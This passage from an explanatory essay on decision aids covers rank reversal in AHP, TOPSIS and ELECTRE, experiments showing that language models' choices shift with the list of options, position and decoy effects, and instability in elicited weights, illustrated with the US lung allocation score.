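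The publications had used these examples to present their methods, so nobody had designed them to cause reversals. In nine of the 13 recomposition failures, the pairwise results formed a consistent order that differed from the published ranking. Cabral and colleagues trace this mainly to scales and ideal points that the methods calculate from the whole list.

The high failure rate calls for caution because any change in the order counts as a failure, even at the bottom. Comparing pairs is also an unnatural use of a min-max formula, because with only two options the formula ignores the size of every difference. Failing the recomposition test shows that scores depend on which options are listed, but adding a realistic option might still leave the decision unchanged.

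The 96.3% is probably too reassuring. The software worsens each losing option by no more than its distance from the next option down, and the last option by no more than the median gap between neighbours. On the flood list, C's habitat index can therefore drop by at most 20 points, to 20. The winner changes only if the index falls below 20, so the flood formula would pass. According to Aires and Ferreira, of ten published cases that Wang and Triantaphyllou re-examined with ELECTRE methods, six failed the winner test and nine produced circular results.

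A formula can also rank the lower options inconsistently even when its top choice is stable. When Cabral and colleagues ranked nine cryptocurrencies with TOPSIS, Bitcoin stayed first no matter how they degraded the others. But in pairwise comparisons, BNB ranked above Litecoin, Litecoin above Ether, and Ether above BNB.

### Stronger judgements, different order

AHP rankings can reverse even when the list of options stays the same. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, found an example in a NASA manual on Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit. Astronauts compared 20 possible capabilities in pairs, recording only which was more important or whether they tied. To apply AHP, NASA coded "more important" as 2, "less important" as 0.5 and a tie as 1.

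Mazurek and Calvo calculated weights for the first six capabilities with the standard AHP method, the *eigenvector method*. It makes each item's weight proportional to the sum of its judgements against all the items, each multiplied by the other item's weight, so beating an important item counts for more. Trash removal came third with 0.163 and a room table fourth with 0.162. When they coded "more important" as 6, the table ranked above trash removal, 0.147 to 0.137, although the astronauts' judgements were the same.

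An alternative, the *geometric mean method*, multiplies an item's n judgements together and takes the nth root. Trash removal and the table each win two comparisons, lose two and tie one, so this method ranks them equally however the judgements are coded. More generally, making all judgements uniformly stronger never changes the method's ranking, because raising each judgement to the same power k also raises every geometric mean to the power k, which keeps their order the same.

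Mazurek and Calvo presented this as a new type of reversal. In a later article, *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices* (Calvo and Mazurek, 2026), they credit earlier researchers with the discovery and measure how often it happens. For each number of items from 3 to 9, they generated 5,000 random sets of judgements. They coded every preference in a set as 2, then as each whole number from 3 to 9, and counted the set as changed if any recoding altered the eigenvector order.

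| Items compared | Order changed | Top item changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 60.9% | 10.6% |
| 9 | 94.5% | 15.5% |

These rates don't estimate how often real AHP rankings would change, because random judgements contradict one another more than a careful person's do, and perfectly consistent judgements never cause this reversal. But AHP's usual safeguard doesn't prevent it. Analysts accept a set of judgements if its consistency ratio, a measure of contradiction, is below 0.10. With preferences coded as 2, the ranking still changed in 94.2% of the nine-item sets that met this standard. That coding makes contradictions look mild, so the standard is easy to meet, and nearly three quarters of the random nine-item sets passed.

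The geometric mean keeps the criteria in order, but the ranking of the options can still change because their totals depend on the size of the weights. If the flood board says only that homes matter more than habitat, either option could rank first, depending on the ratio the analyst uses to code that judgment. On the original scales, a ratio of 1.25 gives homes a weight of 0.56 and puts B ahead by 68.9 to 66.7. A ratio of 2 raises the weight to 0.67 and puts A ahead by 70 to 66.7.

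### Is a reversal an error?

Wang and Triantaphyllou regard rank reversals as faults in a method. Belton and Gear also treated the reversal they described as a shortcoming to repair. The flood example supports this view. If the board accepts a rate of 10 homes per habitat point, B is the better project, and the formula puts A first only because it uses a rate the board never accepted.

Saaty and his collaborators disagreed, arguing that a changed list can legitimately change the decision. Forman and Gass asked in 2001 whether analysts should forbid a method because it permits reversals when there are "reasonable real-world situations in which rank reversal can and should occur". *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies* (Zalkind, 2008) discusses a classic example by Luce and Raiffa. A man enters a modest restaurant in a strange city, where the waiter offers salmon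 at $2.50 or steak at $4.00. He doubts the kitchen and orders salmon. The waiter then returns and says there are also snails and frog's legs. The man detests both, but in his experience only good restaurants serve them, so he switches to steak.

The diner learned something about the steak from the extra dishes, so Zalkind considers this reversal justified. He considers a reversal unjustified if the method changes the order even though the decision maker has had a chance to reconsider and stands by every earlier assessment. This distinction fits the definition of a faithful ranking, which allows the order to change when the facts or the accepted trade-offs change.

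The reversal goes the wrong way even if project D taught the flood board something. D might have made members realise that a flood defence can wipe out a habitat, and they might then care more about habitat. They would then give up more homes for a habitat point, which would strengthen the case for B, but the formula halved the number of homes a habitat point was worth.

Scarcity offers a better defence of the reversal in Belton and Gear's case. A copy of B nearly doubles the supply of whatever the first criterion measures, and people often value a thing less when there is more of it. An art dealer choosing a print to buy, for example, might well value it less after a second copy came on the market. Zalkind describes a convention that fits this reasoning, in which AHP users keep the share-based method for closed settings, where resources are limited, and use another version for open ones.

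However, the dealer could express this by lowering the print's score, and the size of the reduction would depend on the market. AHP's shares cut B's score on the first criterion from 0.82 to 0.45 whether B is a print or a flood wall. If a board will build only one wall, a second identical proposal doesn't make the first protect fewer homes. Saaty states in *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes* that the rank of independent options must stay the same when others come or go, unless the change introduces or removes criteria and alters judgements. This principle also seems to count against the reversal, since the copy does neither. A defender can reply that options are not independent when people score them by comparing them with one another, but then the analyst should check that the dependence is real.

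Figueira and Roy (2009) questioned Wang and Triantaphyllou's interpretation of ELECTRE's results in *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives"*. As Cabral and colleagues summarise the reply, a decision aid doesn't uncover a pre-existing true ranking, and instability reflects margins that the data leave poorly determined. This is convincing for the Irish treatment plant, because neither site 2 nor site 5 outranked the other directly, so their order depended entirely on how they compared with the other sites.

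The same could be true of the flood board. If its members would accept any rate from 5 to 10 homes per habitat point, they have no settled preference between A and B. But then the aid should show the two as undecided, and instead it puts B first on one list and A first on the other. If the board is sure about 10, its preference is settled and the reply doesn't apply. In Belton and Gear's case, B's original lead was small enough to doubt. But after the copy is added, A's lead is about four times what B's was, so a user would be more confident in the order that depends on a duplicate.

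### Fixed scales and their limits

The simplest remedy is to fix the scales in advance, as in the original flood table. D then scores 20, and B's lead over A doesn't change. Each total depends only on that project's own performance, which guarantees option-set independence. (Arrow's theorem, which a later section applies to criteria, includes a similar condition.) TOPSIS needs fixed ideal and worst options as well as fixed scales. Trained models that read the whole list at once may have no end points to fix, a problem covered in the next section.

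AHP has a partial version of this remedy, the *ideal mode*, which divides each score by the best score on the criterion instead of by the sum of the scores. In Belton and Gear's case, B then leads by 0.70 to 0.67, and adding a copy of B can't change that because the copy doesn't raise any maximum. Project D doesn't raise any maximum in the flood example either, so dividing by the maximum would keep B first there too.

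A new option can still reverse the ranking of existing ones if it sets a new maximum. Suppose a fourth option in Belton and Gear's case is 1.5 times as good as B on the first criterion and only as good as C on the others. It comes third, but it cuts B's score on the first criterion by a third, so A overtakes B by 0.65 to 0.59. Saaty and Vargas made this kind of objection in 1984, after Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the maximum. Belton and Gear replied that the weights have to change when the scales do. In this example, raising the first criterion's weight by half relative to the others puts B back in front. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) also recommends linking normalisation to weighting.

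Multiplying scores avoids the problem. In Belton and Gear's case the products are 72 for A and 81 for B, and dividing every score on a criterion by the same number can't change their order. But the ranking then depends on where each scale puts its zero. On the flood table, B leads by 4,800 to 4,000. If the ecologists had started their index 50 points lower, giving every project 50 more points, A would lead by 8,000 to 7,800. Multiplying therefore makes sense only if a score of zero means none of what the criterion measures.

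Fixed end points can also cause problems when an option falls outside them. Suppose a project would protect 1,500 homes but the scale stops at 1,000. If the analyst caps the project's score at 100, the extra 500 homes add nothing to it. If the analyst stretches the scale to 1,500 and keeps the weights, each home loses a third of its value and the other projects may change rank. Letting the score run to 150 preserves the trade-off rate, but it assumes that each of the last 500 homes is worth as much as each of the first 1,000, which the board may never have considered.

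Fixed scales also prevent reversals that should happen. In the restaurant example, the formula would keep recommending salmon after the waiter mentioned the frog's legs, until the diner raised the steak's score.

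## How trained models' scores depend on the list of options

A trained model that reads a whole list at once may have no scale for an analyst to fix. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) describes one such model, Laya. It takes in a text, a question and all the written options as one sequence, and builds a numerical representation of each option. A further layer lets these representations influence one another before the model scores each option. If Laya ranked the flood projects, project A's score could depend on the wording of project C, even though nobody had chosen a scale or weight that connects them.

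Models of this kind usually turn scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If each score depended only on its own option, adding C would enlarge that sum and shrink the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, so the odds between A and B would stay the same. If the odds change, the scores must depend on the list.

### Luce's rule and the problem of copies

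The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that choices follow

P(i | S) = vᵢ / Σ vⱼ,

where S is the list, vᵢ is a positive number for the strength of option i, and the sum covers every option on the list. The ratio of P(A) to P(B) is then v_A to v_B, whatever else is available. This is a version of option-set independence for probabilities.

The rule makes an odd prediction about a *clone*, a copy or near-copy of an option already on the list. Suppose a model gives A 40% and B 60%, and someone adds an exact copy of B. The rule predicts that the copy will take probability from A as well as from B. Amos Tversky's rival theory from 1972, *elimination by aspects*, avoids this. In Tversky's theory, a chooser picks one feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. B and its copy have the same features, so they survive or drop out together, and the copy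 can take probability only from B.

| | A | B | Copy of B | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | 40% | 60% | | 0.67 |
| Luce's rule | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| Elimination by aspects | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.33 |

Both patterns cause trouble for a ranked list. Under Luce's rule the order stays the same, but A's chance of selection falls to 25% because somebody submitted B twice. Under elimination by aspects A keeps its 40%, but B and its copy split B's 60%, so A moves into first place.

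### What happened when researchers added options

Rajput and colleagues tested both predictions on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option without generating any text. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before making 299,463 calls to the model. Jev sorted bank customers' messages, requests to a digital assistant, and news stories by subject. For each text, the researchers first offered only the correct label and the wrong label to which Jev had given the most probability. They then added a third label and measured how much the odds between the first two changed.

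They measured the movement in *nats*, the units of the natural logarithm of the odds. A shift of s nats multiplies or divides the odds by e to the power s. These are the results for banking messages:

| Label added | Typical shift in nats | Factor by which the odds changed | Messages whose top label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 | 1.2 | 5.6% |
| Random banking label | 0.20 | 1.2 | 5.8% |
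| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 | 1.4 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the rival | 0.32 | 1.4 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.52 | 1.7 | 14.7% |

The shifts come from close cases, in which both original labels had at least 5% of the probability. The last column covers all 1,000 messages. Among the close cases, the top label changed in 14 to 16% of messages, and in 31% after a paraphrase. Some of the changes after a paraphrase may be harmless moves from a label to its rewording.

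Jev's answers also vary between identical calls, so Rajput and colleagues ran every list twice to separate this noise from the effect of the added label. Across the banking and assistant tasks, the shifts ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 nats, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17 nats. The smallest shifts are only a little larger than the noise, but averaging over repeated calls removes the noise and leaves the shift. The labels from unrelated subjects moved the odds despite receiving at most 0.1% of the probability.

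Neither theory correctly predicted the effect of adding the paraphrase. The correct label's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, while Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 49%. That small drop fits elimination by aspects, but the theory also predicts that the paraphrase and the original wording would split their combined probability equally, and the paraphrase received only about a third of it. The odds of the correct label against the original wording rose by a factor of about 1.4, while Luce's rule predicts no change and elimination by aspects predicts a doubling.

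Longer lists caused larger shifts. When the researchers padded the list with unrelated labels, the typical shift grew from 0.26 nats at four options to 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255, where the odds changed by a factor of almost three. A shift of 1 nat can turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. If a company acts automatically on every answer above 70%, what it does with a message could depend on how many labels are on its list. Accuracy changed less, falling from 85.3% to 81.4% with unrelated padding and from 85.4% to 83.9% when the researchers used up the task's own labels before adding unrelated ones.

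Khan and colleagues found that Laya's scores also depend on the length of the list. Each doubling of the list moved the odds towards the correct label by 0.24 to 2.07 nats on the model's raw scale. The version with the largest shift divides its raw scores by 5 before converting them, so users would see the odds grow by a factor of about 1.5 with each doubling. Unrelated padding had moved Jev's odds away from the correct label, so a correction for list length that works on one model could make another worse.

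They also tested Laya on the correct label paired with each rival separately. In 22 to 38% of the cases Laya got wrong with the full list, the correct label had beaten every rival in these pairs. A person checking such a list pair by pair would find no comparison that explains the mistake.

All these tasks have known answers. Jev's probability expresses confidence about a fact, such as whether a customer's message concerns an exchange rate, not a judgement of how many homes a habitat is worth. The experiments show that models which read options together can lack option-set independence, but not how far the flood board's own ranking would move.

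### Scoring options one at a time

Showing a trained model one option at a time is the equivalent of using fixed scales. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label and compared the probabilities of "yes". Adding labels then changed the ratio between two labels' probabilities by no more than 0.02 nats. They could put all the questions in one call because Jev's answers barely affected one another.

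However, Jev picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often this way than when it was given the whole list. With 128 labels the gap was wider, at 69.3% this way against 84.9% with the whole list.

Two other models that Rajput and colleagues tested on the close cases show a similar tension. Kev-4B scores each option separately. Adding a third option moved its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, and a paraphrase diluted the correct label almost as much as Luce's rule predicts. A version of Qwen that reads the whole list in its prompt was far less stable, and one added option typically changed its odds by a factor of two or three. But scoring each label separately also gives every irrelevant label a share of the probability, and Kev-4B lost more accuracy than Jev when unrelated padding lengthened the list from 2 to 255 options. Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 57.8%, and Jev's fell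 from 72.9% to 62.7%.

Reading options separately doesn't always reduce accuracy. Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, trained small models that were identical except that some read the options together and others read them separately. When the models started from one already trained to judge how well a single candidate answers a query, separate reading scored 5.8 points higher on a measure that corrects for guessing. When they started from a general-purpose text model, there was no clear difference. Jev's loss of accuracy may therefore partly reflect what it was trained to do. Separate reading needed 5 to 13 times as many passes through the model, which matters for a busy service but much less for a board with three projects.

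Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Consider, Then Choose*. Their method, Runoff, scores each option alone to make a shortlist. It then shows the model the shortlist several times, rotating the order so that every option appears once in each position, and averages the results. On two open models, scoring each option alone was right 63.3% of the time, reading the full list about 68%, and Runoff 69.0%. Shuffling the options never changed Runoff's answers on these models. Without Runoff, shuffling changed 5.3% of Jev's answers and 13.2% of those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

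One of their experiments shows why it helps to remove weak options before comparing the rest. They gave Qwen3-8B lists of 20 options and shuffled only the 17 that it had rated lowest when scoring each alone. The top three options kept their places and letters, but 15.3% of the answers changed, nearly as many as the 17.8% that changed when everything was shuffled. Runoff still doesn't guarantee option-set independence. If a new option reaches the shortlist, the model compares it jointly with the others, and their order may change.

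Another possibility is to compare options in pairs. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) defines a choice function as a rule that picks one or more options from any list, and calls it rational if its choices fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. When a language model is asked to rank the whole list, it often fails this standard, because its ranking depends on the input order and it may omit, repeat or invent options. Ranking the whole list also forces a strict order where the user may be indifferent, such as between an umbrella and a raincoat on a wet day.

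One method asks the model to compare each pair of options in both orders, gives an option one point for every win and half a point for every tie, and ranks the options by points. The choices are consistent as long as the points stay fixed. If someone adds an option and recalculates the points, two existing options can swap places, but only if the model's pairwise answers contradict one another, because when the answers all fit one ranking, the points reproduce it.

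### When the choice involves a trade-off

Shopping resembles the flood board's work more than text classification does, because a cheaper product usually has some disadvantage. It also allows tests with a right answer, because if two products are identical except for price, the cheaper one dominates. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) offered models eight otherwise identical listings, one of them 1% cheaper than the rest. Claude Sonnet 3.5 bought a more expensive one in more than 63% of trials. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. Newer releases generally made fewer mistakes.

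To measure trade-offs, the researchers placed eight products at random in two rows of four, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and estimated how much each feature, including position, contributed to a product's appeal. If being in the top row adds r to the appeal and price subtracts b × ln(price), a product moved from the bottom row to the top keeps the same appeal if its price is multiplied by e^(r/b). For Claude Sonnet 4, r was 1.224 and b was 1.623, so the price could rise by a factor of 2.1. The factor was 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In effect, these models traded position on the page against price, although no shopper had asked them to.

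Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Allouah and colleagues fitted a form of Luce's rule, which assumes that the odds of choosing one product over another don't depend on the other six in the list. The estimated value of a better row is therefore an average over lists of eight, and might be different in a list of three.

A *position effect* can also help or hurt the option listed first. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain ranked list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the product in first place. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that in sets of three products, being listed first lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points across six models. The effect can even reverse when a model is updated, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured the bottom row in its preview version and the top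 row in its official release. Shuffling the list and averaging the results is therefore safer than subtracting a fixed bonus for first place.

### Decoys and compromises

Position effects disappear if every option takes every position equally often, but *decoy effects* may remain. A decoy is an option that one of the two leading options dominates but the other doesn't. Adding a decoy often makes people more likely to choose the option that dominates it, which psychologists call the attraction effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that this can happen even if the chooser considers the same criteria throughout, as long as the choice depends on ranks.

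Suppose only flood projects A and B are on the list, and a decision aid gives each project one point for every rival it beats on each criterion. A wins on homes and B on habitat, so they tie at one point each. Someone then proposes project E, which scores 55 on homes and 60 on habitat. B beats E on both criteria, but A beats it only on homes, because A scores 50 on habitat. B now has three points and A has two. A supporter of A could instead propose a project with 70 on homes and 45 on habitat, which only A beats on both criteria, and A would win by three points to two.

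Language models have shown attraction effects in hiring decisions. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters and found that adding an inferior candidate, or decoy, made the models more likely to choose the candidate who dominated the decoy. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect, and the decoy's gender could make it stronger.

The effect differs across models. Valkanova and Yordanov found that the bias varied more in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. In Jev, a label similar to the rival took probability from it, which is the opposite of attraction. But that label wasn't a true decoy, because it was similar to the rival without being worse on every criterion.

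Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, use one formula to describe these patterns. They write the utility of option j on list S as

uⱼ(S) = vⱼ + Σ vⱼ(k) + Σ vⱼ(k, l) + …,

where vⱼ is the option's own value, the first sum adds the effect of each other option k, and the next adds the effects of pairs. In Luce's rule only vⱼ remains. Attraction is a positive vⱼ(k) when j dominates k. If k is merely similar to j and takes some of its appeal, vⱼ(k) is negative. A positive pair term can describe the *compromise effect*, in which a middling option becomes more popular because extreme ones stand on either side of it. Some GPT models show that effect too. The points system in the flood example wouldn't produce it. A middling option between two extremes comes second on both criteria and gets one point for each, while each extreme gets two points on one criterion and none on the other, so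 all three tie. The two effects may therefore need different remedies.

### How models differ from people

People are also subject to decoys, but a model can react more strongly than the person it advises. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports on experiments in which AI agents responded to small changes in presentation much more than people did.

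Models can also reach similar choices through different trade-offs. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models a choice between a standard and a premium product, preceded by a cue such as "a reasonable treat" or "an ordinary purchase". In the theory they tested, a buyer chooses the premium product if

α_Q × (extra quality) > α_P × (extra price),

where α_Q and α_P are the attention the buyer gives to quality and price. A cue that suggests pleasure should raise α_Q and lower α_P. All 12 models chose the premium product more often after such cues, on average more than twice as often as after practical ones. However, when the researchers varied prices and qualities to see what had changed, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both expected shifts. Another 62% showed one of them and 12% neither. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably reduce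 the influence of the cues. An analyst who corrected these models with a formula fitted to human shoppers would often adjust the wrong trade-off.

In other experiments, models behave more like textbook rational agents than people do. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built AI copies of survey participants from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. A reminder about accuracy made the copies better at favouring true entertainment headlines over false ones when deciding what to share, but had no reliable effect on the people. Across 164 outcomes, the copies' answers correlated with the people's at only about 0.20 on average. Such a copy might resist a decoy that the person it copies would fall for, or the reverse, and the person could not easily tell.

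How much this matters depends on what the aid is for. Zhang and colleagues want to predict what people choose, so they have good reason to include decoy effects. The flood board, however, wants a faithful ranking. If its members would reject a decoy's influence once somebody pointed it out, an aid that reproduces that influence serves them badly, even though it predicts their choices accurately.

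### When the list carries information

Some dependence on the list is reasonable even for a faithful ranking, as with the diner who changes his order after hearing about the frog's legs. In text classification it is often necessary, because the labels divide up the possible answers. Suppose a bank's list includes "wrong exchange rate" and someone adds "wrong exchange rate on a cash withdrawal". A complaint about a cash withdrawal now fits the older label less well, so that label's odds against "unexpected fee" should fall. This may be one reason why Jev was more accurate when it was given the whole list. Flood projects don't divide up a set of answers, so there is less reason for a model to process them together.

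Answers on a survey scale are an intermediate case, since "not very important" can sound more negative when it is the lowest answer available. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a researcher removed answers from questions in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. In an illustrative example about the importance of family, a model puts the chance of "very important" at 84% and that of "not very important" at 7%. Once the researcher drops the lowest answer, "not at all important", the two figures change to 75% and 15%, so the ratio between them falls from 12 to 5. Some probability could reasonably move from the missing answer to its neighbour, but the missing answer had very little, and removing it is no reason to think family less likely to be "very important".

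Information also can't explain why unrelated labels affect Jev, because a news topic reveals nothing about a customer's bank card. It may explain the effect of position. Shops often put popular products at the top, so a model may have learned to treat a high place as a sign of quality. Allouah and colleagues placed products at random in their experiment, so position was unrelated to quality. In a real shop, position may be informative, but sellers can also pay for a high place.

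An analyst can check whether information accounts for a change by supplying that information separately. If project E reveals that walls of a certain type damage the river, the analyst can put that fact in the prompt and run the aid twice, once with E on the list and once without it. If the order of A and B still depends on whether E is there, that fact doesn't explain the change.

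## Why weights elicited from people are unstable

Even an aid whose scores don't depend on the list of options needs someone to supply weights. *Elicitation* means obtaining weights or preferences by questioning a person or a model. Analysts can use several elicitation procedures, and each gives a member of the flood board a different task.

| Procedure | What the board member does |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | Rates the importance of each criterion, for example from 1 to 10 |
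| Point allocation | Divides 100 points among the criteria |
| Swing weighting | Compares going from 400 to 800 homes with going from 40 to 80 on the habitat index |
| Trade-off question | States how many homes she would give up for 10 more habitat points |
| AHP comparison | States how much more important one criterion is than another, from 1 (equally) to 9 (extremely) |
| Inference from choices | Picks or ranks projects, after which an analyst looks for weights that fit |

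Direct rating and point allocation are the easiest methods, but they usually measure importance alone, as do many AHP comparisons. If a member rates homes 8 and habitat 6, the analyst divides each by 14 to get weights of 0.57 and 0.43, though she may not have meant her ratings so precisely. A trade-off question is harder to answer but gives the rate directly. A member who would give up 80 homes for 10 habitat points has a rate of 8 homes per point, or a weight of 0.56 on homes on the original scales. Inference from choices doesn't require people to give numbers, but it needs many choices and assumes that the person chose by something like a weighted sum.

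In experiments, these procedures often produce different weights, and the differences are predictable in direction. If people had settled trade-offs and could report them, the weights would differ only by small errors.

### How the question changes the weights

A criterion's weight should shrink when its range does. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjust their weights far too little when ranges change. On the flood list, narrowing the homes range from 1,000 to 400 should cut the ratio of the homes weight to the habitat weight from 1 to 0.4. If a member makes only half that cut, to 0.7, the weights imply a rate of 5.7 homes per habitat point instead of 10, which puts A ahead of B. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that people adjust more when the procedure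 makes the trade-off explicit.

Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the criteria. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people gave more total weight to the parts of a criterion than to the criterion as a whole. A likely cause is that people start by dividing the weight evenly among the items in front of them and then adjust too little.

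Suppose the flood board's analyst splits habitat into fish, birds and plants, and each project gets its original habitat score on all three. A member who divides her points evenly now gives habitat 75% of the weight, and B leads 75 to 57.5. If the analyst instead splits homes into houses, flats and care homes, the same member gives homes 75%, and A leads 72.5 to 65. The analyst could therefore decide which project wins through the choice of criteria, without changing any score or setting any weight.

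People can rank the same options in opposite orders depending on whether they choose between them or adjust them until they are equally good. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road-safety programmes in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. One would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of the people asked to choose preferred the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same table with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Fewer than one in twenty of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

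The more expensive programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most people who chose between the programmes therefore acted as if a life was worth more than that, while nearly all of those who filled in a number acted as if it was worth less. The researchers argue that people put extra weight on the more important criterion when choosing, because "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give, while filling in a number makes them think about how much of one criterion to trade for another. A decision aid that learned weights from the flood board's past choices could produce different results from one that asked the board's members trade-off questions, even if both calculated correctly.

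### The same question on another day

People also change their answers when asked the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and only the order changed. In controversial cases they changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time on average. Their answers were less stable on questions they found difficult or took longer to answer.

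The surveys behind AI tools that learn from people's moral judgements usually ask each person only once, so they can't show whether her answers change. Random changes in her answers also limit how accurate these tools can be. If a person choosing between two options departs at random from her usual answer 10% of the time, two of her sessions will disagree on 18% of questions, and no model can predict more than 90% of her answers.

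Some changes in people's answers are probably not random. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues asked more than 400 people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in three to five sessions. Participants changed 6 to 20% of their repeated answers on average. The researchers also modeled each person's decisions in each session, and for several participants the model changed significantly between sessions. Simple AI models were less accurate at predicting the decisions of people whose answers were unstable, and their predictions got worse over time. A tool trained on such a person's answers from the first session would gradually stop reflecting their judgments.

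### Asking for the weights of the US lung score

Both kinds of instability appear in the public record of the American lung score. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the allocation rules, published the minutes of the meetings where its lung committee worked on the weights.

Before 2023, the transplant network sorted lung candidates into 36 classes by distance, age and blood type. Within most classes, it ranked them by a lung allocation score from 0 to 100, which combined urgency with expected survival after a transplant. Nobody had written down how many miles a point was worth. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) inferred the trade-off from 6,466 ranked lists for adult donors, using a statistical model that finds the weights most likely to produce the observed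 orders. In their model, a score 25 points higher offset only 143 nautical miles of extra distance.

Each factor's importance was measured as the difference in points between its best and worst values. Distance accounted for 30.9 of the 38.4 total points, or 81%. That share depends heavily on the range of distances, which ran to 4,415 miles. If the range had ended at 1,000 miles, distance would have accounted for 48% in the same model, with the trade-off rates unchanged.

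The model also replaces a rule with an average. Under the old policy, distance didn't affect the ranking of candidates within the same ring around the donor hospital, but candidates in a nearer ring ranked above those farther out, regardless of urgency. A candidate with a score of 90 at 251 miles ranked below one with a score of 50 at 200 miles, while the fitted weights put the sicker patient first. The two rankings were usually similar, with an average correlation of 0.93, but Stewart and colleagues warn that the inferred weights don't necessarily reflect what policymakers intended.

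To find out what people wanted from a new score, the network used AHP. Participants made 16 comparisons, mostly between pairs of six criteria. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, report that 196 people responded to the public exercise. The lung committee did the exercise separately. Staff then converted both sets of weights into trade-off rates and compared them with the old policy, as OPTN (2020) records:

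| Change in a candidate | Worth in nautical miles, old policy | Committee | Public exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less expected survival without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| One day more expected survival with a transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |
| One more point on the old allocation score | 5.7 | 243 | 184 |

These rates apply to distances long enough to require a flight. Under the committee's answers, one point on the old score was worth about 43 times as many miles as under the old policy. Both groups wanted urgency to count for more relative to distance, but one member found the size of the change unsettling and said the answers would have been different if the comparisons had included numbers. The network had considered asking people to choose between detailed scenarios, but staff chose AHP because they thought scenario experiments worked less well with patients.

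The public weights also depended on who took part. According to OPTN's minutes of 15 October 2020, 44% of participants were transplant hospital professionals, 31% were patients and 9% were staff of the organisations that recover organs from donors. The recovery staff ranked past living donors highest and patients who are biologically hard to match lowest. Most other groups ranked past living donors near the bottom, along with placement efficiency. Many of the patients came from the Washington area because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. A later section covers how to combine such groups, but even a perfect method of averaging would produce weights that depend on who answered.

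The question was unclear to some participants. It defined survival after a transplant as survival for one year, but many people commented on living much longer. Committee members said they had kept to one year and would have answered differently about the long term. They saw little reason to give one-year survival much weight, because most recipients live that long. These different interpretations could partly explain why the committee gave urgency 2.8 times the weight of survival, while the public weighted them about equally.

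### Three rounds and an unintended ratio

According to OPTN (2020), the committee's results in September 2020 were largely consistent with those from February. Members then saw the public's results and the trade-off rates, discussed the comparisons over two meetings, and took the exercise again on 23 October. The table shows the committee's weights in percent, followed by the weights in the actual score.

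| Criterion | Committee, September 2020 | Committee, October 2020 | Score from March 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 27.7 | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 10.0 | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biologically hard to match | 19.7 | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 25.6 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past living donor | 9.0 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 8.6 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

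Members had spent much of the discussion worrying about long flights and the costs to small hospitals, so staff were surprised that the weight on placement efficiency fell. At a weight of 6%, a 15-point lead on the old allocation score would have justified sending lungs across the country. One member said the committee probably didn't want a weight that low.

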